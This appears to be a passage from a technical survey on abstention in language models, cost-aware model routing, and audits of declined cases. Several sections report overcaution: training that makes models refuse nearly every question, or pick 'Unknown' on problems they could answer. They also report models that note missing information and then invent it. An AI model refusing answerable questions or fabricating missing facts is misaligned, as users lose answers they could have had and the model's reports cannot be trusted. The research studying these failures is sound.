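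Coverage was much lower on harder questions. Questions in the MuSiQue benchmark combine several facts, and Qwen2.5-7B without retrieved documents answered only 8.9% of them after training. Before training, it answered 7.9% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. Afterward, it answered 3.6% correctly and 5.3% incorrectly. Users therefore got about four fewer correct answers and 71 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. That is a good tradeoff for most uses, but someone who saw only the average over four benchmarks would not know that the model had almost stopped answering this kind of question.

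*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same reward but adjusts the advantage of a refusal after normalisation, lowering it if most attempts at the question are correct and raising it if most are wrong. The timing matters because changing the reward itself would also change the group's average and weaken the signal from rare correct answers. Across the test data, average accuracy was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it. The adjusted method was better at declining the right questions on 17 of 31 datasets. Because that margin is narrow and the results come from one training run of 20 steps, they are better evidence that the method avoids a quick collapse than that it improves on TruthRL.

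Che and colleagues see no contradiction between these results and their own. With a penalty of 1, the intended threshold is already 50%, so group normalisation doesn't move it. The training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering everything wouldn't lose points, in which case the first condition for the collapse wouldn't be met.

This explanation fits the results with retrieval better than those without. Without documents, the untrained models in Wei and colleagues' tests were right on 31–40% of CRAG questions. If the training questions were about as hard, answering everything would have lost points, yet the trained models still answered a third or more of them. Perhaps these models could tell easy questions from hard ones better than the theory assumes. Training settings also seem to matter. In the KARL experiments, the three-way reward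 led to complete refusal with a batch size of 64, but Llama still answered 46% of Natural Questions in the main comparison. The evidence supports a risk of collapse, but it doesn't show that three-way rewards usually cause it.

### Reporting confidence instead of declining

The repair proposed by Che and colleagues is to remove the option to decline during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its score is

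$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

The squared term gives the best expected score when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. Developers apply the threshold only when the model is in use, withholding answers whose confidence is too low. Because the model always answers in training, it keeps getting information about every kind of question, and no shared factor can shrink the training signal to zero.

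The weight $\alpha$ has to exceed 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.79, whereas one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets a perfect 1. The model could then improve its score by getting hard questions wrong on purpose. Che and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2.

On the training mix that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of the questions it could answer rose from 47% to 78–81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The seven-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. In these experiments, a small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state. No one has tested whether the repair works as well when the model states its confidence in words.

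A separate threshold is also easier to adapt. Without retraining the chatbot, the tax office in the earlier example could withhold answers about pensions, which its staff handle well, more readily than answers about foreign inheritances. If refusals were built into the model, the office would have to retrain it whenever its staff changed.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to stop a model partway through a long calculation. A small network reads the model's internal state and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops the model when this estimate falls below a chosen value, which saves computation and avoids errors. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the system declined 90% of the problems, accuracy on the rest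 was 64%, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

The estimate was informative, but a threshold this strict still discards many correct answers. On 1,000 problems, the model would get 160 right if it answered them all and 64 right if it answered only the 100 most promising. Moving the threshold out of training lets a developer see this loss and lower the threshold to recover the other 96 correct answers.

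### What an "Unknown" option does

Models can also decline questions they could answer because of how a prompt presents the choices. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems that gave a list of facts and a conclusion to mark true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

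The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option and asked the same models the questions they had declined. The models answered about 66% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Offering an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had a similar effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions made little difference.

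Ling and colleagues conclude that much of this abstention comes from the extra option rather than real uncertainty. The 66% figure supports this less than it may seem to, because a model that knew the answers to a third of these problems and guessed the rest would get about the same result. Such a model should still answer at a penalty of 1 but decline at 4.5. In logic problems, "Unknown" can also mean that the facts don't settle the conclusion, which is a definite claim about the problem. That may be why the models attributed 95–100% of their refusals to the problem rather than to their own ability.

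Other evidence is harder to explain by uncertainty alone. In about 41% of the declined cases, the model's written reasoning had already reached the correct conclusion before it chose "Unknown", according to a second model that read the reasoning. In the Gemma family, larger instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" less often. Among versions of Olmo-3-7B, adding the "Unknown" option raised the probability of that answer most after supervised instruction tuning and least after reinforcement learning, so a developer whose model declines too much shouldn't assume that reinforcement learning is the cause.

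### Models that decline too little

In mid-2025, most models had the opposite problem of answering when they should have abstained. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks about a dose, and others relied on a false assumption. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined or pointed out the problem. When models did abstain, they were generally right to do so.

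Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set with missing patient information. Larger models were hardly any better. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning lowered recall by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Some models wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then invented it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found internal signs that reasoning models could detect when a problem had no solution, though they often answered anyway.

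These results are consistent with training on a right-or-wrong reward, which gives a model no incentive to decline. The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But they do show why developers want to reward abstention. A test made up only of unanswerable questions is a poor guide to whether that reward has made a model abstain too often, because a model that refused everything would have perfect recall.

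### Topics, languages and dialects

Training that doesn't cause a collapse could still make a model decline to answer too often in some subjects. Results from Gao and colleagues give some evidence of this. They trained Llama only on Natural Questions and tested it on other subjects, including BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. If the model refused harder questions more often, refusals should become less common down the table.

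| Test | Correct before training | Declined after R-Tuning | Declined after three-way reward | Declined after KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 39% | 57% | 54% | 41% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 56% | 66% | 57% | 33% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72% | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 82% | 88% | 18% | 9% |

After R-Tuning, the model declined most on the science questions, which it had answered best. The three-way reward led it to decline slightly more biomedical questions than search queries, although it had been much more accurate on the biomedical ones. Another version of the same model, trained with a right-or-wrong reward, got 66% of the biomedical questions right. The three-way version attempted only 43%, so for at least 23 of every 100 biomedical questions, it declined and the other version answered correctly. Only KARL's refusal rate rose with difficulty.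 Since the datasets also differ in format and wording, the subject may not be the cause of these refusal patterns.

Training could plausibly make a model refuse more often in some languages and dialects, but these studies compare datasets and types of question, so they offer little evidence on this. Zhang and colleagues warn that their remedy for search agents could lead to more refusals on minority cultures and low-resource languages. It estimates the model's chance of answering each training question correctly and gives a larger reward for refusing when that chance is low. Models often do worse on these subjects, so people who ask about them could repeatedly get "not enough information". Zhang and colleagues don't test this. A higher refusal rate in one language would not by itself show a problem, because the model may be less accurate in that language, and refusing would then spare its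 speakers some wrong answers.

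## Why cost-aware routers neglect the hardest queries

A chatbot that routes queries between models never refuses a query, so its coverage is always 100%. But it can still neglect a category of queries by sending them to a model that will almost certainly get them wrong. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes a common aim of routing as sending simple queries to small, cheap models and complex ones to larger models. The standard rule for balancing accuracy against cost does this only up to a certain difficulty, and sends queries harder than that to the cheap model.

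### The usual rule

For each query, the router predicts the accuracy $\hat q_i$ and the cost $\hat c_i$ of every available model $i$. It then picks the model with the highest value of

$$\hat q_i - \lambda\,\hat c_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much predicted accuracy each extra unit of money must buy. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove that this rule gives the highest expected accuracy for a given average budget, with a suitable $\lambda$ and the right way of breaking ties. The proof takes the predictions as given, and they warn that the rule fails if the accuracy predictions are poor.

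With one cheap and one strong model, the rule escalates a query when

$$\hat q_{\text{strong}} - \hat q_{\text{cheap}} \;>\; \lambda\,(\hat c_{\text{strong}} - \hat c_{\text{cheap}})$$

The left side is the gain from escalation. A low chance of success with the cheap model doesn't justify escalation unless the strong model would do sufficiently better. Learning to defer with a fee has the same form, with a person in place of the strong model.

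*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the usual rule differs from the popular description of routing as choosing the cheapest model that clears a quality bar. Suppose the bar is a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the cheap model has a 55% chance on a query while the strong one has a 99% chance. The cheap model would get the query because it clears the bar, but the usual rule would send it to the strong model if the extra cost were low enough.

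Some systems use a cascade instead, in which the cheap model answers first and the system decides whether to try a stronger one. A simple cascade escalates whenever the first answer looks unreliable, so it escalates the hardest queries first. Dekoninck and colleagues derive a more efficient version that also accounts for how much the next model would help. In their example, the first answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the second model would raise this to 60%. At a high enough $\lambda$, the system returns the first answer even though it is probably wrong.

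### Where a stronger model helps most

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, use the Rasch model from educational testing to show which queries this rule neglects. A model with ability $\theta$ answers a query of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta-d)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose the strong model has ability $\theta_1$ and the cheap one $\theta_2$. Escalating a query then raises its chance of a right answer by

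$$\sigma(\theta_1-d)-\sigma(\theta_2-d) \;=\; \frac{\sinh(\Delta/2)}{\cosh(\Delta/2)+\cosh(d-m)}$$

with $\Delta=\theta_1-\theta_2$ and $m=(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$. Difficulty appears only in $\cosh(d-m)$, which is smallest at $d=m$ and grows without limit in both directions. The gain therefore peaks midway between the two abilities and vanishes for very easy and very hard queries. With $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=0$, it takes these values:

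| Difficulty | Cheap model right | Strong model right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.02 |

Suppose the strong model costs two cents more per query and $\lambda$ is 0.1 for each cent of cost, so escalation must raise the probability of a correct answer by at least 0.2. The router then escalates queries with difficulties between about −1.1 and 3.1. It sends the cheap model the queries that model gets right more than 76% of the time, and also those it gets right less than 4% of the time. At a difficulty of 4, the strong model is more than six times as likely to be right, but the router still sends the query to the cheap model because the gain in probability is less than 0.2.

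Suppose a homework service receives 1,000 questions and can escalate at most 200. Six hundred of the questions are easy ($d=-2$), 200 are moderate ($d=1$) and 200 are hard ($d=4$).

| Questions escalated | Easy: right | Moderate: right | Hard: right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 528 | 54 | 4 | 58.6% |
| The 200 moderate ones | 528 | 146 | 4 | 67.8% |
| The 200 hard ones | 528 | 54 | 24 | 60.6% |

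The service would get the highest accuracy by escalating the moderate questions. Its report would then show 67.8% overall, but not that students with hard questions almost always got wrong answers. Unlike the cases a selective classifier declines, these questions count in the score, but the average doesn't show their results separately. The relevant comparison in routing is with the strong model, which would have answered more of them correctly.

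This result depends on the shape of the success curves. If the strong model could solve most of the hardest queries, the gain would be largest there. For example, increasing $\theta_1$ from 2 to 8 would raise the gain at a difficulty of 4 from 0.10 to 0.96. "Hardest" therefore means hard for the strongest model available, and better models will change which queries a router neglects.

Wang and colleagues found that Rasch curves closely fitted the results of 26 models. They then escalated one fifth of the queries at a time from a cheap model to an expensive one. Overall accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher when they escalated the second-hardest fifth than when they escalated the hardest. Escalating the second-hardest fifth also worked significantly better on three of four other datasets.

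A related result from Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, is harder to interpret. They ranked school mathematics problems by the number of steps in the solution and tested whether this ranking predicted when a large model would fix a small model's mistake. The ranking did no better than chance, which they attribute to large models fixing the most mistakes at medium difficulty. But a version that allowed for such a peak did no better, so the number of steps may be a poor measure of difficulty.

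### Queries with long answers

Providers usually charge by the length of the text a model processes and writes, so the extra cost of escalation varies by query. In the example above, if the answer were long enough to make escalation cost an extra ten cents, the gain would have to be above 1 to justify it. That is impossible, so the router would never send such a query to the strong model.

Hard queries also tend to have long answers. Wang and colleagues found a Goodman and Kruskal's gamma of 0.52 between answer length and difficulty. Gamma compares pairs of queries and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship. A router that escalated difficult queries should therefore tend to escalate those with long answers, but the cost term pushes it toward queries with short answers, an effect Wang and colleagues call length reversal.

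In their data, escalating the fifth of queries with the shortest answers gave an accuracy only 1.6 points lower than escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the cost. They call this preference for short answers "accuracy hacking". The saving is real because each correct answer counts equally in the score, but a user whose question needs a long answer is more likely to get the weaker model.

Even perfect information about difficulty can lower a router's score. Wang and colleagues tested a hypothetical router that had this information and escalated the hardest queries first, from a weak model to Claude Opus 5. With a budget of $40 per thousand queries, it scored 6.4 points lower than a router that picked between the same two models at random. Its escalations brought smaller gains, and the budget covered fewer of them because the hardest queries also tended to have the longest answers.

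### Six commercial routers

Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs also tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 queries from 17 benchmarks on subjects such as coding, mathematics and office work. As a baseline for each router, they chose randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that matched the router's average cost.

None of the 14 settings beat the random choice, and 13 were significantly worse, by 1.4 to 10.5 percentage points. Part of the gap came from the choice of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, but some routers didn't have access to it. When Wang and colleagues limited the comparison to models available when each router was last updated, five settings were statistically indistinguishable from the random choice and the other nine were still worse.

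The routers' choices had little to do with a query's difficulty. The association (gamma) between difficulty and the chosen model's ability was at most 0.18, and in several settings it was near zero or negative. Most routers sent nearly all the queries from each benchmark to one model, so they could send hard questions in a generally easy subject to a weak model and trivial questions in a hard subject to a strong one.

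The evidence for length reversal was mixed. In five settings, queries with longer answers went to significantly cheaper models, but in another five they went to significantly more expensive ones.

These results don't establish that the cost-accuracy rule caused the neglect. OpenRouter's products choose models popular for each type of task, and vLLM's router considers only accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that buyers probably judge all these routers by accuracy and cost anyway, which gives developers little reason to improve their handling of the hardest queries. But a router may also ignore difficulty because difficulty is hard to predict.

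### Scoring the treatment of hard queries

Wang and colleagues propose an evaluation that would reward escalating hard queries. It puts queries that at least half the models fail into a "hard band", which contained 26.2% of their test set. The score in this band is the share of queries the router escalates, regardless of cost or whether the answers are right. For the remaining queries, the evaluation measures accuracy and cost as usual. It uses each model's average cost for every answer, which removes the reward for choosing queries with short answers. It also checks predictions of difficulty within each benchmark, so a router can't do well just by recognising the subject.

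Reporting the share of hard queries escalated would make the neglect visible, but it measures spending rather than results. A router could get a perfect score on hard queries by sending them all to an expensive model that fails every one. Wang and colleagues justify this scoring by assuming that users would want the more capable model to try anyway. They accept that others may disagree and treat this part of the evaluation as optional.

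They also built a router that predicts difficulty and sends every query above a threshold to Opus 5. When its training data covered the same subjects as the test, it escalated more of the hard band than random choice did under most budgets. On subjects missing from its training data, the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

On unfamiliar subjects, the router's overall accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points below random choice at the three budgets tested. There was little to gain, because even on hard queries Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash by only 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6. For this pair of models, escalating more hard queries would be costly and might help few users.

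### When the smallest model is usually the right label

A router can neglect hard queries even if its training objective has no cost term. Developers often label each training query with the cheapest model that answers it well, then train the router to predict that label. If most queries have the same model as their label, the router can predict most labels correctly by always choosing that model.

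In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained three routers to choose among four models from Google's Gemma 4 family. The training data was 12,000 general instructions, and the smallest model was the right label for 79.3% of them. All three routers learned to choose that model for almost every query, and their accuracy on test labels was 79.3% to 79.4%. One router sent 621 queries to a model that was too small and one query to a model that was too large.

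To find the cause, Garg and Sagtani shuffled the labels to remove any connection with the queries. Accuracy was still 79.3%. Replacing the information about each query with random numbers gave the same result. The routers had therefore learned how common each label was and almost nothing about which queries needed a larger model. Reinforcement learning can similarly lead a model to refuse nearly everything, but these routers still produce an answer.

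Giving rare labels more weight in training stopped the collapse. The router then identified 55% of the queries that needed the largest model and 9% to 13% of those that needed the two middle ones. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable, but the evidence is weak. Averaged across the four models, the router identified 31% of the queries that needed each one, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%.

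The collapse did more harm on medical exam questions, where the smallest model was right 43% of the time and the largest 83%. One question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The router sent it to the smallest model, which answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models got it right.

### Queries that only look unsolvable

Grading errors can also teach a router that escalation is pointless. Garg and Sagtani used a language model to grade most answers, and by its grades, all four models failed on 17% of the queries. But a length limit had cut off 65% of the answers to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the grader often marked down answers that had the right letter. It gave the largest model full marks on 58% of the MMLU questions, but when that model's choice was readable, it was correct 82% of the time.

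The same errors roughly halved the apparent benefit of escalation on MMLU. The largest model beat the smallest by 29 points according to the answer key, but by only 16 according to the grader. A router trained on the grader's labels would therefore classify many queries as unsolvable even though a larger model could solve them.

But some grading errors made queries look easier. On the medical questions, the grader accepted fluent explanations that ended in the wrong answer, and it put the share of unsolvable questions at only 3%. Garg and Sagtani estimate 17% from the answer key. Their estimate may be too high because it matches the largest model's error rate, and a smaller model could have solved some of the questions that the largest model missed.

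Whether a query is unsolvable also depends on which models are available. DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, solved 47% of the supposedly unsolvable MMLU questions it tried and 36% of the medical ones.

### Routers that can't tell which model will succeed

Cost does not seem to be the only reason routers neglect hard queries. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with $\lambda=0$, so that only accuracy mattered. The best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that always picked a model with the best available answer.

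Most of this gap came from hard queries, defined as those that about 30% of the models or fewer answered correctly. Depending on the benchmark, they made up 8.5% to 43.2% of the queries but 53.3% to 80.7% of the gap. On average, the routers missed an available correct answer 5 to 12 times as often on hard queries as on easy ones.

Some of that difference follows from the definition of a hard query. A random choice among nine models is wrong 78% of the time if only two can answer the query, but 11% of the time if eight can. The more telling evidence is that the routers picked the strongest overall models about as often on hard queries as on all queries, even though the ability to solve hard queries was spread much more evenly across models.

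Lucky guesses by the other models don't seem to explain most of the gap. When Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model on one benchmark and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were right, about 93% of the gap remained. Using 13 times as much training data and a larger network for reading the queries, and training that network further, raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt, because the query alone may not reveal which model will fail.

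### Paying for the strongest model unnecessarily

Routers can also make the opposite mistake and use an expensive model when a cheaper one would do as well. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied routers that pick the highest-scoring model within a cost limit for each query. On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the most expensive model, once the limit was high enough. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the equally good models used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

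To find out why, Lai and colleagues split each router's scores into each model's average score and the part that varied by query. They then counted how often the scores ranked the more expensive of two equally good models higher. For three types of router, the average scores alone ranked the expensive model higher 93% to 99% of the time, while the query-specific part did so only 46% to 49% of the time. The routers had learned which models were good in general but not when a cheaper one would do. That could explain both failures, because such a router sends most queries to the same model, and the budget determines which one.

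The paper's router, EquiRouter, learns to prefer the cheaper model when two do equally well. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on RouterBench at 89.1% of GPT-4's cost. Removing the preference for cheaper models raised the cost only to 89.3%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, measured how often policies used too little or too much computation on 423 competition mathematics problems. In their system, escalation meant using more computation with the same model, for instance by having it correct itself or having several copies discuss the problem. A cautious policy based on each problem's difficulty level used too little computation on 27.4% of problems and too much on 12.5%. Policies with larger language models as routers used too little on 6%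 to 11% and too much on 63% to 71%. These policies solved 80% to 83% of the problems, compared with 65% for the cautious policy, but used at least five times as much computation.

### The case for neglecting hopeless queries

Sending a query to the cheapest model can be sensible when no available model can solve it, since paying more would only buy another wrong answer. In their evaluation, Yang and colleagues count all the computation spent on a problem that no method solved as waste. Under Lai and colleagues' definition, using GPT-4 on a query that every model fails is overpayment. It can also be sensible to favor moderate queries over hard ones that a stronger model sometimes solves. In the homework example, escalating the hard questions instead of the moderate ones would give right answers to 20 more students with hard questions but 92 fewer with moderate questions.

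This argument assumes that all correct answers are equally valuable. In the homework example, escalating a hard question would be as worthwhile as escalating a moderate one if a correct answer to the hard question were worth about 4.6 times as much. That is plausible in medicine, where a rare and difficult case may also be the most dangerous. A developer could account for this by multiplying the predicted accuracy by the value of a correct answer, but standard benchmarks don't provide such values.

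The router must also identify which queries even the strong model can't solve. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the gamma correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.59 on familiar subjects but only 0.12 on unfamiliar ones. In a new subject, a router that doesn't send seemingly unsolvable queries to the strong model will therefore hold back many that the model could have solved.

When a query really is hopeless for both models, declining it or passing it to a person could serve the user better than either model's answer, but a router that must choose a model can't do this. At a difficulty of 6 in the Rasch example, the cheap model is wrong 99.8% of the time and the strong model 98% of the time. The strong model's mistakes may also be more convincing, as the fluent medical answers that fooled the grader suggest.

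Letting a router decline queries brings back the problem of coverage. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested routers that could also abstain, and chose the cheapest one that met set limits on selective risk and coverage in an audit. On new queries, the chosen router broke at least one limit in 32% of deployments, more often by answering too few queries than by making too many errors.

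## How to find out what a policy is leaving out

The routers that Hu and colleagues tested had passed an audit of selective risk and coverage, but neither measure includes what happens to a declined query. To find that out, an evaluator needs evidence about the declined cases. The table lists six checks, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Data it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Published coverage and selective risk | How high could the error rate be with every case included? |
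| Breakdown by category | A log of declined cases and their categories | Which kinds of case does the model decline? |
| Forced answers | The model's hidden answers and the true ones, for a sample | Would the model have been right? |
| Causal estimate | The decisions people made on deferred cases, and the true answers | Did deferral make those decisions more accurate? |
| Calibration test | Confidence scores and true answers for a reference set | Is the model as unsure as it should be? |
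| Randomised trial | Outcomes for everyone, with and without the system | Are people better off? |

### Bounds from published figures

Suppose a company publishes only its model's coverage $c$ and selective risk $r$. If $d$ is the model's unknown error rate on the declined cases, the full-coverage risk is

$$R_{\text{full}} = c\,r + (1-c)\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c\,r \;\le\; R_{\text{full}} \;\le\; c\,r + 1 - c$$

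The lower limit assumes the model would have got every declined case right, and the upper limit assumes it would have got every one wrong. In the example of 1,000 scans, a selective risk of 4% at 90% coverage means the model's error rate on all the scans could be anywhere from 3.6% to 13.6%. System risk has the same limits, where $d$ is the error rate of whoever decides the declined cases.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of cases the model declines, so the bounds are informative at 99% coverage and of little use at 60%. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) simulates two classifiers that are right on 86% and 81% of the cases they answer, with coverages of 55% and 62%. The bounds put the first classifier's accuracy on all cases between 47% and 92%, and the second's between 50% and 88%. The actual accuracies are 86% and 74%. The first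 classifier therefore leads by 12 points on all cases, compared with 5 on the cases each one answers, but the bounds can't establish which classifier is better.

A second point on the risk-coverage curve helps. If the hospital also reported a selective risk of 5.9% at 95% coverage, a reader could work out that the model made 56 errors on 950 scans, compared with 36 on the first 900. The 50 extra scans would therefore account for 20 errors, an error rate of 40%. The possible range for full-coverage risk would also narrow to between 5.6% and 10.6%. A curve that continues to full coverage shows that risk directly.

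Bounds are valid only if the published coverage is calculated over every case, including those with missing outputs, which some evaluators may drop first. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning from patient records, counts a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong. But a model can get credit for deliberately abstaining in some cases, where the correct verdict is "indeterminate" because either data are lacking or the medical evidence is ambiguous. To get that credit, it must identify which of the two reasons applies.

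### Coverage and error by category

An operator can calculate coverage, the share of cases the model answers, for each category from the system's log soon after launch, because this doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Large gaps show up even in small samples. If a model answers 33% of cases in one group and 70% in another, a sample of 100 cases from each gives a margin of error of about nine points on either figure.

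To judge whether declined cases were handled better elsewhere, the operator needs the coverage figure and, for each category, the error rate on answered cases and the error rate of whoever decided the rest. Rabanser and Papernot recommend breaking down a selective classifier's shortfall by sensitive attributes, such as race or sex, and documenting the fallback policy for declined cases. If the evaluator also has the model's answers at full coverage, they can use the group-agnostic reference to separate the existing gap between groups from the part the threshold added.

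An evaluator who tests 200 categories at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten to look unusual by chance. The evaluator can identify these false alarms by repeating the check on new cases, which takes longest for the rarest categories.

The problem is harder when nobody has recorded the category that matters. In the chest X-ray example, the model failed on patients who had fluid around the lung but no chest tube. A breakdown by age, sex and diagnosis could miss this. To find it, the hospital would first have to think of recording whether each patient had a tube.

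Reading a random sample of declined cases is one way to find such categories. If a type of case makes up at least 6% of declined cases, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A radiologist might notice that many of the X-rays lack tubes. But someone has to recognise the pattern, and a single example may not be enough. The sample also excludes cases that the model answers confidently but wrongly, so the evaluator should read a sample of those errors too.

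### Forced answers

An evaluator who can switch off the option to decline can estimate $d$ directly. The procedure is to draw a random sample of declined cases, make the model answer them and compare its answers with the truth. With $n$ cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{d\,(1-d)}{n}}$$

If the model gets 40 of 100 cases wrong, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and halving it would take 400 cases. The model declines only a tenth of all scans, so this margin adds only about one point of uncertainty either way to the full-coverage risk. The evaluator can therefore put that risk between about 6.6% and 8.6%, instead of between 3.6% and 13.6%.

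The sample should include enough cases from each category of interest. If only ten of the 100 show a particular disease, the margin of error for that disease is about 30 percentage points. The evaluator also needs true answers for the sampled cases. These cases are often the hardest to label, so getting the answers may require a specialist or a further test.

Some forced answers will be right by luck, especially on true-or-false questions like those Ling and colleagues used, so the evaluator should compare the result with what guessing would give.

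Outside evaluators often can't force a model to answer. Choe and colleagues give the example of a company whose free image classifier sometimes declines to answer and whose paid version always answers. A customer wants to know how accurate the paid version is before buying it. Choe and colleagues call this accuracy the counterfactual score and treat the hidden answers as missing data.

If a model sometimes answers the kinds of case it usually declines, you can estimate its accuracy on all cases, including the ones it declined. Suppose it answers 50 easy cases and gets them all right. On 50 harder cases, it declines 80% at random, answers the other ten and gets eight right. Its selective accuracy is 58 out of 60, or 97%. But each of the ten harder cases it answered represents five, so it would probably get about 40 of those 50 right, for an accuracy of 90% on all 100.

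Estimating a model's accuracy on the cases it declines from the cases it answers requires two conditions. The test cases must be independent of the model's training data, so that the decision to decline can't depend on the true answer except through the input. Every kind of case must also have some chance of getting an answer. A fixed confidence threshold breaks the second condition, because the model never answers below it. Its accuracy below the threshold could be anything, and more data on the answered cases would not narrow the range.

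In practice, the evaluator has to estimate how likely the model is to decline each case. Choe and colleagues combine these estimates with predictions of how well the model would do:

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{1-R_i}{1-\hat\pi(x_i)}\,\big(S_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $\hat\mu(x_i)$ is the predicted score on case $i$, $S_i$ is the actual score, $R_i$ is 1 if the model declined, and $\hat\pi(x_i)$ is the estimated chance of declining. The second term uses the answered cases to correct the predictions, giving more weight to those the model would usually decline.

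The combined method was tested on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 cases each. When flexible methods supplied the two estimates, its 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on predictions alone missed it at least 64% of the time, and weighting alone gave intervals about twice as wide as the combined method's. But when simple linear models supplied the estimates, the combined method's intervals missed the true difference in every run, so the formula doesn't correct for a poor model of when the classifier declines.

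The method also gave the right result in one test on photographs where both classifiers used fixed thresholds. Choe and colleagues explain that the classifiers happened to decline similar images and would have scored about equally well on them. An evaluator without access to the hidden answers couldn't have known this.

### Requiring a share of the hidden answers

A company can defeat this kind of audit by using a fixed threshold. Choe and colleagues therefore propose that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version of the model that reveals its hidden answer on an agreed minimum share of the cases it declines. At a share of 5%, an evaluator would need about 2,000 declined cases to get 100 hidden answers. The vendor could keep the model itself secret.

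Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, object that random abstention is impractical or unethical when the cases involve people, since no one defers a patient to a doctor at random. That is a good reason not to let the model decide a random share of deferred cases, but the proposed rule only requires the vendor to show an evaluator some of the model's answers. A doctor could still decide every deferred scan without seeing them.

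Choe and colleagues cite an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot to show why such a rule might be needed. By their account, it found 16 incidents in which the software handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. A safety statistic that counted only crashes with the software in control would leave out these incidents. Evaluators can also prevent this omission by counting any crash that occurs soon after a handover.

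Once the hidden answers are available, evaluators have to decide whether good ones count in the model's favour. Suppose a second model behaves like the one that answered 60 of 100 cases, but would get only 60% of the harder 50 right instead of 80%. Its accuracy on all cases is 80%, compared with 90% for the first model. But a score by Condessa and colleagues gives credit for declining cases that the model would have got wrong, and the second model scores higher on it, 0.72 to 0.66. The second model makes better use of its option to decline, but the first is better if someone may need its hidden answers, for example when a driver is too inattentive to take over.

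### What deferral did to the deferred cases

Whether deferral helped also depends on the people who took the cases. Palomba and colleagues treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask how it affected the deferred cases. They distinguish situations where the evaluator can see the model's answers on those cases from situations where the evaluator can't.

If those answers are available, each deferred case has both a human decision and a model's answer. The average effect of deferral is then

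$$\tau = \text{people's accuracy on deferred cases} - \text{the model's accuracy on the same cases}$$

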